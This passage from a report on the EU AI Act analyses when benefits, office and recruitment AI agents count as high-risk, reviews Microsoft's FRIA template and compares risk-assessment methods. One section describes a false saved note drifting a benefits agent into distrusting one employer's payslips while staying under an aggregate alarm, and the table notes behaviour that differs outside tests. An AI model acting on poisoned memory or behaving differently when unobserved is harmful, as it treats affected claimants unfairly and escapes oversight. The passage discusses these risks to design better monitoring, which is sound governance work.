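The benefits agent is easy to classify, but later changes to it are harder to classify. Suppose the software company planned and tested a tool for reclaiming overpayments before selling the agent. If the city later switched the tool on, it would have to update its FRIA, but the change would probably not be a substantial modification. If the city's IT department built and connected such a tool itself, the city might have made a substantial modification and taken on the provider's duties.

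The city's overall figures can hide drift caused by saved notes. Suppose the agent normally asks 3 per cent of the 40,000 recipients, or 1,200 people, for extra evidence each month. The number varies by chance but would rarely exceed 1,300, so the city sets an alarm at that level. Then a false note makes the agent distrust payslips from an employer with 500 workers on the benefit, and it asks 105 of them for extra evidence instead of the usual 15. The monthly total rises to 1,290, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

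If the city counted requests by employer, it would see seven times the usual number at this one. The FRIA can help because the city has already had to identify the groups its agent is likely to affect. If the city monitored each of those groups separately, it would use the assessment every month.

The city could also prevent this kind of drift by starting every review without notes from earlier ones and keeping the same version of the model. But then the agent could not learn that an employer really does issue false payslips.

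### An office assistant that ranks applications

Suppose a caseworker has a general office assistant for writing emails and summarising documents. The caseworker gives it 200 benefit applications and asks it to rank them by urgency. The office can process 20 applications a day, so those at the bottom of the list wait ten working days.

This use is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which include the example of a system that assesses applications for income support and prioritises them when an authority has limited capacity. Ranking involves a judgement about the applicants, so it is not a narrow procedural task. The use remains high-risk even though the caseworker can change the order.

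But the same assistant could do other work in the office without being high-risk. Under the draft, a tool that only determines which department should handle an application is not high-risk. A chatbot that gives a caseworker a fact from the file, such as an applicant's age, can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A caseworker could move between these uses in a single conversation.

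The provider's and the city's duties depend on how the provider described the assistant. If the provider advertised it for all kinds of office work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the assistant was high-risk from the start. The provider should then have met the requirements for high-risk systems, and the city should have done a FRIA before using the assistant in this way.

If the provider did exclude such uses, the city may have changed the assistant's intended purpose. The European Commission warns that a deployer who does this can become the provider of a high-risk system. The city would then need technical documentation and risk management for a product whose inner workings it does not know. It is unclear whether one caseworker's request is enough to make the city a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies and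 their customers.

The premise about intended purpose is much stronger here than for the benefits agent. The law can classify the use, but nobody decided to introduce an AI system for ranking applications, so there was no obvious point at which to do an assessment. The city could create one by blocking the assistant's access to application files until somebody has done a FRIA. A staff rule alone would be easier to introduce, but the city would have to check the assistant's logs to see whether people followed it.

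### A private employer's recruitment agent

A private company uses an agent to find and select job candidates. The agent searches professional networks, contacts promising people, ranks their applications and drafts rejection emails. A recruiter makes the final choice from a list of five.

The agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify as high-risk both tools that search online platforms for candidates and tools that rank applicants for a recruiter who can override the result. The system must appreciably influence the hiring decision, but it does not have to determine it. A tool that only writes a job description from requirements a recruiter chose can be exempt, but one that also compares candidates with that description and recommends some of them cannot.

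The software's provider therefore has to manage risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The employer doesn't need a FRIA unless it provides a public service, but it would probably need a DPIA, because the agent evaluates people automatically and affects their chances of getting work.

This combination could miss people whom the agent never finds. If the employer tells the agent to look for five years of uninterrupted experience, people who took parental leave may never hear about the job, and because they do not apply, they receive no rejection to challenge. The provider cannot foresee every employer's criteria. A DPIA covers people whose data the agent uses, but may overlook people whose profiles the agent never opened. A FRIA would start from the groups that the employer's use is likely to affect, so it would be more likely to include them.

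The gap comes from the list of deployers in Article 27, and it also exists for a simple program that scores CVs, so it is not evidence that agents do not fit the Act. But an agent can make the consequences worse by handling everything from the search to the rejection before a recruiter looks at any application.

An older recruitment agent might be exempt for a while even from the provider's duties. The draft guidelines describe a transitional rule under which systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. As its memory changed, such an agent could come to behave very differently while its design stayed the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

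### Joining agent methods and legal assessments

Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template* is one attempt to connect the assessment of rights with the controls on an agent. It has questions about eight rights or groups of rights in the EU Charter, including non-discrimination, data protection and the right to an effective remedy. The deployer rates the impact on each from none to high and lists safeguards. For the system as a whole, the deployer rates severity, probability, the number of people affected and whether the effects are reversible.

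The template then matches rights with software controls. A bias detector supports non-discrimination, restrictions based on data sensitivity support privacy, and human approval supports the right to an effective remedy. A tamper-evident log supports all the rights. This lets an assessor see which control is supposed to protect a right and test whether it does.

Some of the matches are doubtful. The recipient needs a real chance to challenge a suspension afterwards, so approval beforehand is not a remedy. The template has questions about complaints and human review, but its table of controls does not include a complaint procedure. The template also leaves out the right to social assistance, the most obvious right for the benefits agent, and has no section for an inventory of tools and permissions.

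The template's legal information also needs correcting. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules and addresses deployers of high-risk systems in general, although Article 27 covers only some of them. The private employer could still use the template voluntarily. It includes a record of consultation with affected communities, which Article 27 does not require. It also requires an update after significant changes and a review at least once a year, but a yearly review would be too slow to catch the false note about an employer.

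In the table below, the first four rows are methods for examining an agent's risks and the last three are assessments under EU law.

| Method | Unit assessed | Evidence used | People considered | Timing | Legal force | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based risk register | The agent's components and powers | Known risks and expert scores | Users and others, in broad terms | During design, then after changes | None | Harm from an agent that works as intended |
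| Hazard analysis (STPA) | Commands and feedback between people and systems | Expert analysis of the control structure | Anyone whose losses the analysts include | During design, then after changes | None | How often each event happens |
| Behaviour and security tests | Whole runs of the agent | Observed actions | People represented in the test cases | Before launch, then after changes | Providers must test, but can choose the method | Rare cases and behaviour that differs outside tests |
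| Action scores such as AURA | A single action | Ratings by a model or a person | Depends on the dimensions chosen | Before the action | None | A severe harm hidden by an average |
| Provider's risk management | The system and its intended purpose | Tests, analysis and reports from use | Users and affected people, including vulnerable groups | Throughout the system's life | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | Local conditions, such as slow complaints handling |
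| FRIA | One deployer's use of the system | Provider's information and local knowledge | Groups affected by that use | Before first use, with updates | Binding on certain deployers from December 2027 | Unnoticed drift, and most private employers' systems |
| DPIA | A use of personal data | Description of the data, purposes and safeguards | Mainly people whose data the organisation uses | Before high-risk data use, with reviews | Binding since 2018 | Rights that assessors do not connect with data |
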